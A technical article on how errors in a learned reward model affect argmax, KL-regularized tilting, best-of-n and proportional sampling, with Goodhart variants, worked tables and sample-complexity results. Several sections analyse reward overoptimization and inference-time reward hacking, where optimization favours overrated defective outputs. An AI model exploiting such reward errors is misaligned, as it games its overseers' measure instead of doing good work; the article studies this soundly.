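# How errors in a learned reward affect sampling and maximization differently

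## Learned rewards, their errors, and four ways to act on them

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives an AI system's output a numerical score for quality. Developers use reward models when people can recognize good work more easily than they can define it. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimization algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

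A learned reward always has some error, and how much harm the error does depends on how the reward is used. Sampling outputs at random with a preference for high rewards exposes a system to different errors than searching for the single output with the highest reward.

### How a reward model comes to be wrong

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place a layer that returns one number. Annotators see a prompt with two answers, a and b, and mark the better one. The link between the marks and the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r and that

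P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With a lead of one point, *a* wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. Training fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change the fit. The zero of a fitted reward is therefore arbitrary, which matters for one of the procedures below.

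Some of the error comes from the labels. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Other errors come from shared human biases and from a shortage of data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use a notation that keeps the pieces apart. For an output y,

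U(y) = V(y) + X(y).

Here V is the true reward, meaning how good y is by the standard that matters. U is the proxy reward, the number the reward model gives, and X is the error. Nobody observes V directly, so experimenters who need it usually treat a large reward model's score as the true reward, call it the gold reward, and train a smaller model to imitate the large one. The reference policy π0 is the distribution of outputs before any use of the reward. For a language model, π0(y) is the probability of answer y to a given prompt. The formulas below hold for one prompt at a time.

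The error tends to be largest where the reward model had little training data. Training minimizes the average loss over the sampled pairs, so a gross mistake about answers that almost never appear barely raises the loss. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. If the two answers in every pair have the same value for some feature, the comparisons can't determine that feature's weight. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the fitted weights converge to the true ones only in a semi-norm, a measure of distance that is zero along directions in which the compared answers never differ.

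More data of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Given unlimited comparisons from π0, it converges to the best approximation for π0's outputs, which generally differs from the best approximation for the trained policy's outputs. They illustrate this by fitting a very small network to samples from the middle of a square with a bumpy reward surface. The network ranked pairs well there, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved outward. In a summarization task, they reweighted the original comparisons to resemble the current policy's outputs and refitted the reward model between stages of training. The win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold reward, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%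 without new labels.

That result is better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its size. In a single-run ablation, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%, but anchoring the penalty to a more recent policy while keeping the old reward model was enough to reach 67.5%. The weights were also ratios raised to the power 0.001, so most of them were close to one.

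Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to which answers a reward model scores badly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined policies trained by direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Policies with a stronger pull towards the reference policy produced answers closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet scores from an ensemble of reward models varied more on those answers. Variation between scores does not necessarily mean they are wrong, and distance to a single central point is a crude measure, but the finding is evidence against treating "far from the data" as equivalent to "badly scored".

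### Argmax, and what a KL penalty makes of it

The most direct way to use a score is argmax, which chooses ŷ, the output with the highest proxy reward among all possible outputs. Reinforcement learning that maximizes only the mean score leads to the same result. No policy can have a mean score above U(ŷ), and a policy reaches U(ŷ) only by putting all its probability on ŷ, or on several outputs if they tie. Without a tie, a perfectly trained language model would give the same answer every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse does not depend on any error in the reward and would happen even if X were zero everywhere.

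Developers therefore penalize departures from π0. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)), summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives ŷ has divergence log(1/π0(ŷ)), so certainty about an output that was once a one-in-a-million event costs 13.8 nats. KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

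E_π[U] − (1/λ) KL(π‖π0),

where E_π is the average over outputs of π and a larger λ means stronger optimization. Many papers write β for 1/λ.

This problem has an exact solution. Define the exponential tilt of π0,

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ π0(y) exp(λU(y)).

Multiply the objective by λ, which does not move its maximum, and gather everything under one average:

λE_π[U] − KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / π(y))] = log Z(λ) − KL(π‖π_λ).

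The term log Z(λ) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes KL(π‖π_λ), which is zero only when π = π_λ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument for whole sequences of an agent's states.

So an ideal maximizer with a KL penalty is a sampler. It gives some probability to every output that π0 could produce, and favors better-scoring outputs by an exponential factor. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with π0 as the prior and exp(λU) as the evidence. On this reading, training can fail in two ways. The target distribution can be wrong because U is wrong, or training can miss the target. The second failure is fairly common in practice, because a run may stop early or the model may be unable to represent π_λ, so statements about the exponential tilt apply only to the ideal maximizer.

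### Sampling in proportion to reward

The tilt belongs to a wider family. Reward-proportional sampling draws each output with probability

P(y) = b(y) w(U(y)) / Σ b(y′) w(U(y′)),

where the base b is either π0 or uniform and w is a positive function of the score. With b = π0 and w(u) = exp(λu) the result is the exponential tilt. With b = π0 and w(u) = u it is the linear sampler, in which doubling the score of an output doubles its weight.

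The arbitrary zero of a fitted reward affects the linear sampler but not the exponential tilt or argmax. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies all the weights of the exponential tilt by exp(λc), which cancels in the normalization. It also preserves the ranking of outputs, so argmax is unchanged. In the linear sampler, a large positive c makes the scores nearly equal in proportion and moves the sampler back towards π0, while negative scores make it meaningless. The linear sampler therefore needs a reward with a meaningful zero, such as a probability of being correct, and Bradley-Terry fitting does not supply one.

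Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are the main example with a uniform base. They build an object, such as a molecule, in random steps from an empty start, and different sequences of steps may lead to the same object. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) compares the process to liquid running through a network of pipes whose junctions are the partly built objects. At every junction the inflow must equal the outflow, and the flow that ends at a finished object x must equal its positive reward R(x). The total flow at the start is then Z, the sum of all the rewards. A trained network estimates the flows and, at each junction, picks the next step with probability proportional to the flow along it. If the estimated flows meet these conditions everywhere, a finished object x appears with probability R(x)/Z, however many routes lead to it. There is no reference policy,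 so an object that ordinary practice would never produce is as likely to appear as a familiar one with the same reward.

The derivation of the exponential tilt also covers this case. For a uniform base over N objects, the KL divergence is log N minus the entropy of the policy (its average of −log π), so the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. With λ = 1 and log R as the score, the tilt is R(x)/Z. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence and add rewards at intermediate steps to correct for objects that several routes can reach. They observe that after removing both the entropy bonus and those intermediate rewards, the optimum of the same training algorithm is the object with the largest R(x). They attribute the poor results of an early attempt to train GFlowNets by ordinary reinforcement learning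 to these two omissions.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the language model untouched. It draws n outputs from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from π0 scores at most U(y), and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly less. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

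F(y)^n − G(y)^n,

because the winner is y when all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself.

Beirami and colleagues prove that for language models, whose outputs are discrete, log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from π0. For years papers reported it as the exact value. The formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no single output has positive probability. The quantile of a random draw, F(y), is then uniform between 0 and 1, so best-of-n multiplies the density at quantile q by nq^(n−1), and the average of log(nq^(n−1)) under the new density is log n − (n−1)/n.

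The counterexample is a fair coin with reward 1 for heads. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 2^(−n), and its divergence from the coin never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the old formula gives more than 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output. If δ is one in a million and n = 100, this bound is about 0.02 nats, which is negligible. The old formula is therefore usually safe for long free-form answers, but it fails for short answers and for any prompt on which the model is already nearly certain.

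A softer version keeps the n draws and makes the choice random. Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces, picks draw i with probability proportional to exp(λU(y_i)). (The paper uses λ for a temperature, the reciprocal of the λ here.)

### From the reference policy to argmax

A three-output example from the same paper can illustrate all of these procedures. The reference policy gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the highest-scoring output is also the least likely.

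| Procedure | A | B | C | Mean score | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 3 | 46.3% | 19.3% | 34.4% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 0.81 | 2.91 |
| Best-of-4 | 31.6% | 49.8% | 18.5% | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Linear sampler | 14.0% | 38.2% | 47.8% | 0.46 | 1.09 |
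| Proportional to score, uniform base | 1.6% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Argmax | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.82 | 3.00 |

At λ = 0 the exponential factor is 1 for every output, so the tilt is π0. The tilt multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of outputs a and b by exp(λ(U(a) − U(b))), so as λ grows, the higher-scoring output eventually becomes far more probable than the other, however rare it was under π0. Best-of-n is likewise π0 at n = 1, and as n goes to infinity, F(y)^n goes to 0 for every output except the top scorer. The linear sampler has no parameter like λ or n. For given scores it has one fixed distribution between these extremes, and adding 1 to each of the three scores would cut its probability of C from 48% to 8%.

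Between the two ends, the routes differ. The tilt at λ = 3 and best-of-4 have moved almost equally far from π0, but the tilt has a clearly higher mean score because the exponential tilt attains the highest mean proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under assumptions it describes as strong, that best-of-n behaves approximately like a tilt with λ close to √(2 log n)/σ when n is large, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. On this estimate, λ rises very slowly with n. But *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that at finite n best-of-n need not resemble the tilted distribution at all, and in the three-output example it stays visibly short of the best trade-off until n is around 50.

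Soft best-of-n depends on both n and λ. With n fixed, it equals π0 at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. It approaches the exponential tilt as n grows with λ fixed. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* bounds the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilt by sinh²(λ/2)/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats with this bound takes about 45 draws at λ = 3 and about 55,000 at λ = 10.

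This is because best-of-n picks only among draws from π0, and ŷ is unlikely to be among them until n exceeds roughly 1/π0(ŷ). The coverage of π0 is how much probability it already gives to the outputs a better policy would produce. Poor coverage keeps best-of-n from finding excellent answers, and also from finding rare answers whose learned reward is far too high.

### Kinds of error, and tails

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score U also selects for high noise X, so the winner's true reward predictably falls short of its score. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge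 misreads speeds beyond its design limit. In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy without acting through whatever made it track the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour length because informative answers tend to be long, after which optimization produces length without the information. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy.

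Regressional Goodhart on its own can be mild. Let the conditional-mean curve m(u) be the average true reward of reference-policy outputs whose proxy reward is u. If the noise is normal and independent of the true reward V, m(u) lies below u at high scores but keeps rising, so more selection still brings better outputs. Overoptimization, the range in which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, requires worse errors than this. Experiments have found that true reward can rise and then fall as optimization continues.

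Errors in a learned reward can do more harm when very large errors are more frequent. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. For example, the chance that a normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by 10 standard deviations is about 10^(−23), and the chance that it exceeds it by 20 is smaller by a further factor of more than 10^65. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. In the formal definition that Kwa and colleagues use, this means that e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0. A power law such as P(X > x) = x^(−3), for x above 1, is heavy-tailed, and doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 makes exceeding it only eight times rarer.

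*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast in selection. Normal errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, whereas power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's can make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scorers. No real reward model has a strictly heavy tail, because a model with a limited input length can score only finitely many texts and so has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed when its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over their range.

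## What a given error does to the output distribution

An error in the learned reward does harm only if a procedure makes the affected outputs more likely. For the idealized procedures described so far, a short calculation shows which outputs each one makes more likely.

### One curve and five sets of weights

The linear sampler, the exponential tilt, best-of-n, soft best-of-n and argmax all work by reweighting. Each multiplies the reference probability of an output by a factor that depends on the output's proxy reward and on nothing else about it:

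π(y) = π0(y) g(U(y)), where E[g(U)] = 1.

Here and below, E, Var and Cov without a subscript refer to the reference policy. An excellent answer and a worthless one with the same score get the same factor, so they keep the ratio that π0 gave them. Only their average true reward matters, and that average is the conditional-mean curve m(u). Grouping the outputs by score gives

E_π[V] = E[g(U) V] = E[g(U) m(U)].

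A reward model's errors therefore affect the mean true reward only through the shape of m and the distribution of scores. For a given reward model, the procedures differ only in how much weight they give each score.

| Procedure | Factor g(u) at score u | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sampler | u / E[U] | u_max / E[U] |
| Exponential tilt | exp(λu) / Z(λ) | exp(λu_max) / Z(λ) |
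| Best-of-n | n F(u)^(n−1) | n |
| Soft best-of-n | n E[exp(λu) / (exp(λu) + S)] | n |
| Argmax | 1/p_max at the top score, 0 below it | 1/p_max |

In the table, u_max is the top score and p_max its probability under π0, F(u) is the probability that one draw scores at most u, and S is the sum of exp(λU) over the other n − 1 draws. The best-of-n entry assumes that scores vary continuously, and the argmax entry assumes that ties are broken in proportion to π0. For a sampler with a uniform base, the same formula holds with the uniform distribution in place of π0. The curve m is then an average over all possible outputs with a given score, so it may look quite different. For example, high-scoring outputs might be good work among the answers a language model normally gives but nonsense among arbitrary strings.

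Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the best-of-n case in terms of percentiles. Let Q(q) be the mean true reward of outputs whose score exceeds a fraction q of reference outputs. Best-of-n then has mean true reward

∫ Q(q) n q^(n−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves that order leaves it unchanged. As n grows, the weight quickly concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. At n = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, so almost half of the result depends on the top 1% of reference outputs. That 1% has little effect on an average over all reference outputs.

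Real reinforcement learning need not obey the formula. An actual run adjusts the parameters of a neural network in small steps, and each step moves the probabilities of many outputs at once. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual training method, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Each output y has a feature vector φ(y), and its log-probability is, up to a constant shared by all outputs, the inner product of φ(y) with the trained parameters. When training maximizes proxy reward without a KL penalty, this inner product changes at the rate

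π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, summed over all other outputs z,

where A is an output's score minus the current mean score. By the second term, an output gains probability when outputs with similar features score well, whatever its own score. By the first, an output with an above-average score gains faster if it is already common. Two outputs with equal scores can therefore end up with very different factors.

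Shang and colleagues draw two conclusions about training that do not carry over to the ideal optimum, which is all the calculations below describe. First, if the proxy and true rewards differ only on outputs that are rare enough under π0, training on either reward produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. Longer training requires these outputs to be rarer, and the dependence on training time is exponential. Second, some errors can help. A common, mediocre answer can take up probability and stall training for arbitrarily long, and wrongly giving that answer a low score may then make the true reward grow faster.

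### Accuracy on average and accuracy in the tail

Because g(U) averages to one, the gain over the reference policy is a covariance:

E_π[V] − E[V] = Cov(g(U), V).

For the linear sampler, g(U) = U/E[U], so the gain is Cov(V, U)/E[U]. Both the covariance and the mean are averages over reference outputs, which are often the outputs developers used to fit the reward model. Someone who knows the true rewards of a sample of reference outputs can therefore estimate the gain without running the sampler. The gain cannot exceed the standard deviation of V times the standard deviation of U, divided by E[U], so a reward whose scores are all within a few percent of one another hardly changes π0, however accurate it is.

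For the exponential tilt, differentiating the factor exp(λU)/Z(λ) with respect to λ multiplies it by U − E_λ[U], where the subscript λ marks an average under the tilted policy. Hence

dE_λ[V]/dλ = Cov_λ(V, U).

The slope at λ is the same covariance as before, but computed under the distribution that the optimization has produced so far. At λ = 0, it measures the reward model's accuracy on ordinary reference outputs. As λ grows, the tilt moves probability toward high scores, and the covariance depends more and more on whether the reward model's scores separate good from bad among outputs it already rates highly. The total gain is the integral of these slopes from 0 to λ. A test on reference outputs therefore shows the direction of the first small step but may provide little information about later ones.

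*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under soft best-of-n, true reward V can peak only where its covariance with the score is zero. With finite n, this covariance is taken within each pool of n draws and averaged over pools. The condition for ordinary best-of-n has the same form, with the score replaced by log q, the logarithm of the percentile. Best-of-n weights an output at percentile q by n q^(n−1), which equals n exp((n−1) log q), so it is an exponential tilt of strength n − 1 with log q as the score. If n is treated as continuous, true reward rises with n as long as V and log q have a positive covariance among the outputs that best-of-n selects. The value of log q is never above zero and changes little near the top percentile. Outputs at percentiles 0.999 and 0.999999 differ by only 0.001 in log q, so best-of-n barely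 distinguishes them until n is in the hundreds or thousands, even if their raw scores are far apart.

Overoptimization requires m to fall somewhere. If m never decreases, its covariance with any increasing function of the score is non-negative under any distribution, so stronger optimization by the tilt or by best-of-n never lowers the mean true reward. Errors that only flatten m reduce the gain from optimization without turning it into a loss.

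Writing U = V + X splits the slope of expected true reward under the tilt into Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X), so true reward falls as λ rises only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance. If X and V are independent under π0, they stay independent under the tilt, because the weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX). V then has the same distribution as if the tilt had used V itself, so the error does not reduce expected true reward at a given λ. This result requires the average of exp(λX) to be finite, which it is not for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues study.

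Independent error increases the tilt's KL divergence from π0. If the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the tilt has mean true reward λ and a KL divergence from π0 of λ²(1 + s²)/2 nats. At s = 1, half of that divergence comes from favoring outputs with high X.

### A rare output with too high a score

Suppose π0 produces three classes of output. Ordinary outputs have probability 0.899 and U = V = 1. Good outputs have probability 0.1 and U = V = 2. Defective outputs have probability 0.001 and V = 0, but the reward model gives them a score of U = 4 in the first version and U = 20 in the second. A third version keeps U = 20 but lowers the probability of defective outputs to one in a billion and raises the probability of ordinary outputs by the same amount. Each cell gives the share of defective outputs and, in parentheses, the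 mean true reward.

| Procedure | Probability 0.001, score 4 | Probability 0.001, score 20 | Probability one in a billion, score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% (1.10) | 0.1% (1.10) | 1 in a billion (1.10) |
| Linear sampler | 0.4% (1.18) | 1.8% (1.16) | 2 in 100 million (1.18) |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 1 | 1.7% (1.21) | 99.999% (0.00) | 13% (1.07) |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% (1.64) | 1.0% (1.64) | 1 in 100 million (1.65) |
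| Best-of-100 | 9.5% (1.81) | 9.5% (1.81) | 1 in 10 million (2.00) |
| Best-of-1000 | 63% (0.74) | 63% (0.74) | 1 in a million (2.00) |
| Soft best-of-1000, λ = 1 | 1.7% (1.21) | 63% (0.45) | 1 in a million (1.23) |
| Argmax | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

If defective outputs score 4 and λ = 1, the tilt gives the three classes the weights 0.899e = 2.444, 0.1e² = 0.739 and 0.001e⁴ = 0.055, so defective outputs make up 1.7% of the total. If they score 20, their weight becomes 485,165 and the other two are negligible. Best-of-n returns a defective output whenever the n draws contain at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. A score of 2.01 would have the same effect on best-of-n as a score of 20, because either one ranks defective outputs above good ones.

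The mean true reward of best-of-n in the first two versions is 2(0.999^n) − 0.899^n. It rises while the main effect of extra draws is to find good outputs, peaks at 1.91 for n = 38, and is below the reference policy's 1.10 from n = 599 onward. The linear sampler barely optimizes the learned reward, so errors in that reward do it little harm, but its mean true reward never comes near 1.91.

Mean true reward under the tilt also rises and then falls as λ increases, as the covariance formula predicts. At λ = 0, the covariance of V and U is 0.087 if defective outputs score 4 and 0.069 if they score 20, so true reward rises at first in both versions. With a score of 4, the covariance reaches zero at λ ≈ 1.5, where mean true reward peaks at 1.25. With a score of 20, it reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.08, where mean true reward peaks at 1.103, compared with 1.099 without optimization.

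The tilt attains the highest mean proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, which is a standard argument for using it, but these figures also show that its mean true reward can be lower than that of best-of-n at the same divergence. Best-of-38 has a KL divergence of 2.19 nats from π0. With defective outputs at a score of 4, the tilt at the same divergence (λ ≈ 2.32) has a higher mean proxy reward than best-of-38 (2.41 against 2.06) but a lower mean true reward (0.99 against 1.91). The extra proxy reward comes from defective outputs, which make up 36% of the tilt's outputs and 3.7% of best-of-38's.

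The tilt can also do better than best-of-n. If defective outputs score 2.01, best-of-n does exactly as badly as before, while the tilt at λ = 10 reaches a mean true reward of 1.98 with only 1.1% defective outputs. The tilt gives an output scoring 2.01 only slightly more weight than one scoring 2, but best-of-n picks it over any number of outputs scoring 2.

Rarity protects some procedures much more than others. Making defective outputs a million times rarer, at one in a billion, makes best-of-1000 almost perfectly safe. The tilt still produces them 13% of the time, because their weight is a billionth of e^20, or 0.49, compared with 3.19 for all other outputs combined. At λ = 1, each extra point of score makes up for a 2.7-fold drop in probability, so even one-in-a-billion rarity offsets an advantage of only 20.7 points. Argmax gets no protection from rarity as long as the output is possible.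 If π0 gives an output zero probability, no tilt can produce it, since the limit of the tilt is argmax over the support of π0, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes. A search over all possible outputs could still find it.

Under argmax, an overrated output matters only if it ranks first. Under best-of-n, its effect depends on its rank and frequency, but not on the size of the error. The linear sampler and the exponential tilt are sensitive to both frequency and size, and the effect grows in proportion to the score for the linear sampler and exponentially for the tilt. Soft best-of-n responds to size much as the tilt does, up to a limit set by the output's frequency.

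Best-of-n multiplies no output's probability by more than n, the limit in the last column of the first table, because y can win only if at least one of the n draws is y, and the chance of that is at most n π0(y). This bound doesn't depend on the reward, so it also holds for soft best-of-n and any other rule that returns one of n draws, even if an adversary chose the scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives the exact factor for continuous scores, which is close to n only near the top of the ranking. An ideal tilt has no comparable limit unless the scores are bounded. If they lie between 0 and R, its factor is at most exp(λR).

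Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the limit to bound the error rate on selected outputs in terms of the error rate on reference outputs. Suppose the reward model and the true reward disagree about the order of two random reference outputs with probability ε, counting a tie in only one of the two rewards as half a disagreement. They then disagree about the order of a best-of-n output and a reference output with probability at most nε. In the example, ε is 0.2%, so the bound at n = 100 is 20%, and the actual rate is 9.6%. Sriraman and Block object to using average squared error to measure reward models for best-of-n, and the example supports their objection. Raising the defective score from 4 to 20 multiplies the average squared error by 25, from 0.016 to 0.4, but does not change what best-of-n returns.

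A bound by Gui and colleagues expresses the dependence on frequency in terms of true reward. If two curves Q differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, the mean true rewards of best-of-n differ by at most the range of V times 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is itself at most the range times nδ. In the example, turning the defective outputs into good ones while keeping them at the top of the ranking would raise the mean true reward of best-of-100 by 2(1 − 0.999^100), or about 0.19, the largest difference the first bound allows. Until n approaches 1/δ, a defect in the top fraction δ has little effect on the results, so an evaluation with a small n is unlikely to reveal it.

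This also affects how experimenters measure the tilt. Computing Z(λ) exactly would mean scoring every possible output, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and computes the gold reward and the divergence exactly on that pool. Averaged over random pools, this procedure is soft best-of-8192, so it can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of 8,192. In the one-in-a-billion version of the example, such a pool has about an 8 in a million chance of containing a defective output. The estimate would almost certainly be a mean true reward of 1.23 with no defective outputs, although the tilt has a mean of 1.07 and a defective share of 13%. The approximation is good for errors that are reasonably common under π0.

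### Small errors

A learned reward also makes small errors on nearly everything it scores. Here the exponential tilt has an advantage over argmax, provided that the standard is the objective the tilt is meant to maximize. Let

J(π) = E_π[V] − (1/λ) KL(π‖π0)

be the KL-regularized objective with the true reward in it. Let π* be the tilt by V, which maximizes J, and π̂ the tilt by U, which is what a developer gets. The rearrangement that produced the tilt shows that λJ(π) equals a constant minus KL(π‖π*), so the loss from using the wrong reward is

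J(π*) − J(π̂) = KL(π̂‖π*)/λ.

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same identity both for a model's outputs and for the random noise from which the model generates them. Since U = V + X, the policy π̂ is π* tilted by the error: π̂(y) is proportional to π*(y) exp(λX(y)). Expanding the divergence for small λX gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (λ/2) Var*(X),

where the asterisk marks the variance under π*. The loss is second-order, meaning that halving every error cuts it to a quarter. The mean of X drops out, so a constant error is free. This holds for each prompt separately, and a reward model may therefore be generous to one prompt and harsh to another at no cost, as long as it treats all answers to the same prompt alike.

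Argmax has a first-order loss. If no error exceeds δ in size, then

V(ŷ) ≥ U(ŷ) − δ ≥ U(y*) − δ ≥ V(y*) − 2δ,

where y* is the output with the highest true reward. Argmax can thus lose up to twice the largest error, and it may come arbitrarily close to doing so. With errors of at most 0.1, an answer worth 1 may score 0.9 and lose to an answer worth 0.81 that scores 0.91. For the tilt, the same limit on the errors guarantees a loss in J of at most λδ²/2, since the variance of a quantity between −δ and δ is at most δ². At δ = 0.1 and λ = 1 that is 0.005. The tilt's loss in J also never exceeds 2δ, and this becomes the smaller of the two bounds once λ is above 4/δ, or 40 in this case. Strong enough optimization thus removes the advantage.

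The quadratic loss is a loss in J, and the mean true reward by itself can change in proportion to the error. To first order, that change is λ Cov*(V, X). If a reward model understates every difference by 10%, so that X = −0.1V, the tilt behaves as if λ were 10% smaller. The mean true reward falls by about 0.1λ Var*(V), but the policy also stays closer to π0, and in J the two effects cancel to first order. The result is therefore less reassuring for someone who uses the KL penalty only as a precaution and doesn't value closeness to π0 for its own sake.

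The approximation also requires λX to be small on every output that matters, including very rare ones. In the one-in-a-billion version of the example, defective outputs are so improbable under π* that (λ/2) Var*(X) is about 0.00000006, but the exact loss is 2.5. The approximation fails because an error of 20 multiplies the probability of a defective output by hundreds of millions, far outside the range in which the expansion is valid.

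How close a single overrated output is to mattering follows from one more derivative. Raising the score of output y by a small amount x changes the mean true reward of the tilt by about

λ π_λ(y) (V(y) − E_λ[V]) x.

Overrating an output y does harm only if y is worse than the current average, and the harm is proportional to the probability y already has under the tilted distribution. Overrating a rare output, even by a lot, therefore has almost no effect until its score is high enough to make it common.

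### How much data a small loss requires

The quadratic loss reduces how much data a learner needs. With n independent ratings, estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√n. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² ratings if the loss is proportional to the error, but on the order of 1/ε if it is proportional to the square of the error. In the quadratic case, cutting the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

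Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove the faster rate for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a prompt, gives one answer and observes a reward. Earlier analyses added the reward errors under π̂ and π*, which gives a first-order bound and hence a rate of 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues instead bound the loss by λ times the average squared error under a policy between π̂ and π*.

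Their algorithm first collects enough ratings of outputs from π0 to bring the error below 1/λ everywhere, so that tilting π0 by the estimated reward gives outputs roughly the probabilities they have under π*. It then collects ratings of outputs from this tilted distribution to refine the estimate on the outputs π* is likely to produce. The total number of ratings is on the order of λ²D² + λ/ε, ignoring the scale of the rewards and a factor for the richness of the class of reward functions. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest ratio between the squared difference of two candidate rewards on any one output and their average squared difference under π0. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least the smaller of λ/ε and 1/ε² ratings, up to constants and the same richness factor. For pairwise comparisons, the upper bound contains a further factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible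 reward.

The faster rate holds only while the penalty is strong relative to the remaining error. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the boundary for a fixed set of n ratings of outputs from π0. With S prompts, A answers per prompt, and C the largest ratio of π* to π0, the best achievable loss is, up to logarithmic factors,

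- λSAC/n, as long as λ is below about √(n/(SAC));
- √(SAC/n) for larger λ, the ordinary slow rate.

Their algorithm lowers the estimated reward of each answer, and lowers it more when the answer has fewer ratings, so that rarely rated answers don't gain probability from chance overestimates. The strength of the penalty also matters when the learner chooses answers as it goes. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss accumulated over T rounds with K possible answers by about λK log²T under a strong penalty and √(KT) under a weak one. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the 1/ε rate also holds for a penalty with the two arguments of the divergence exchanged.

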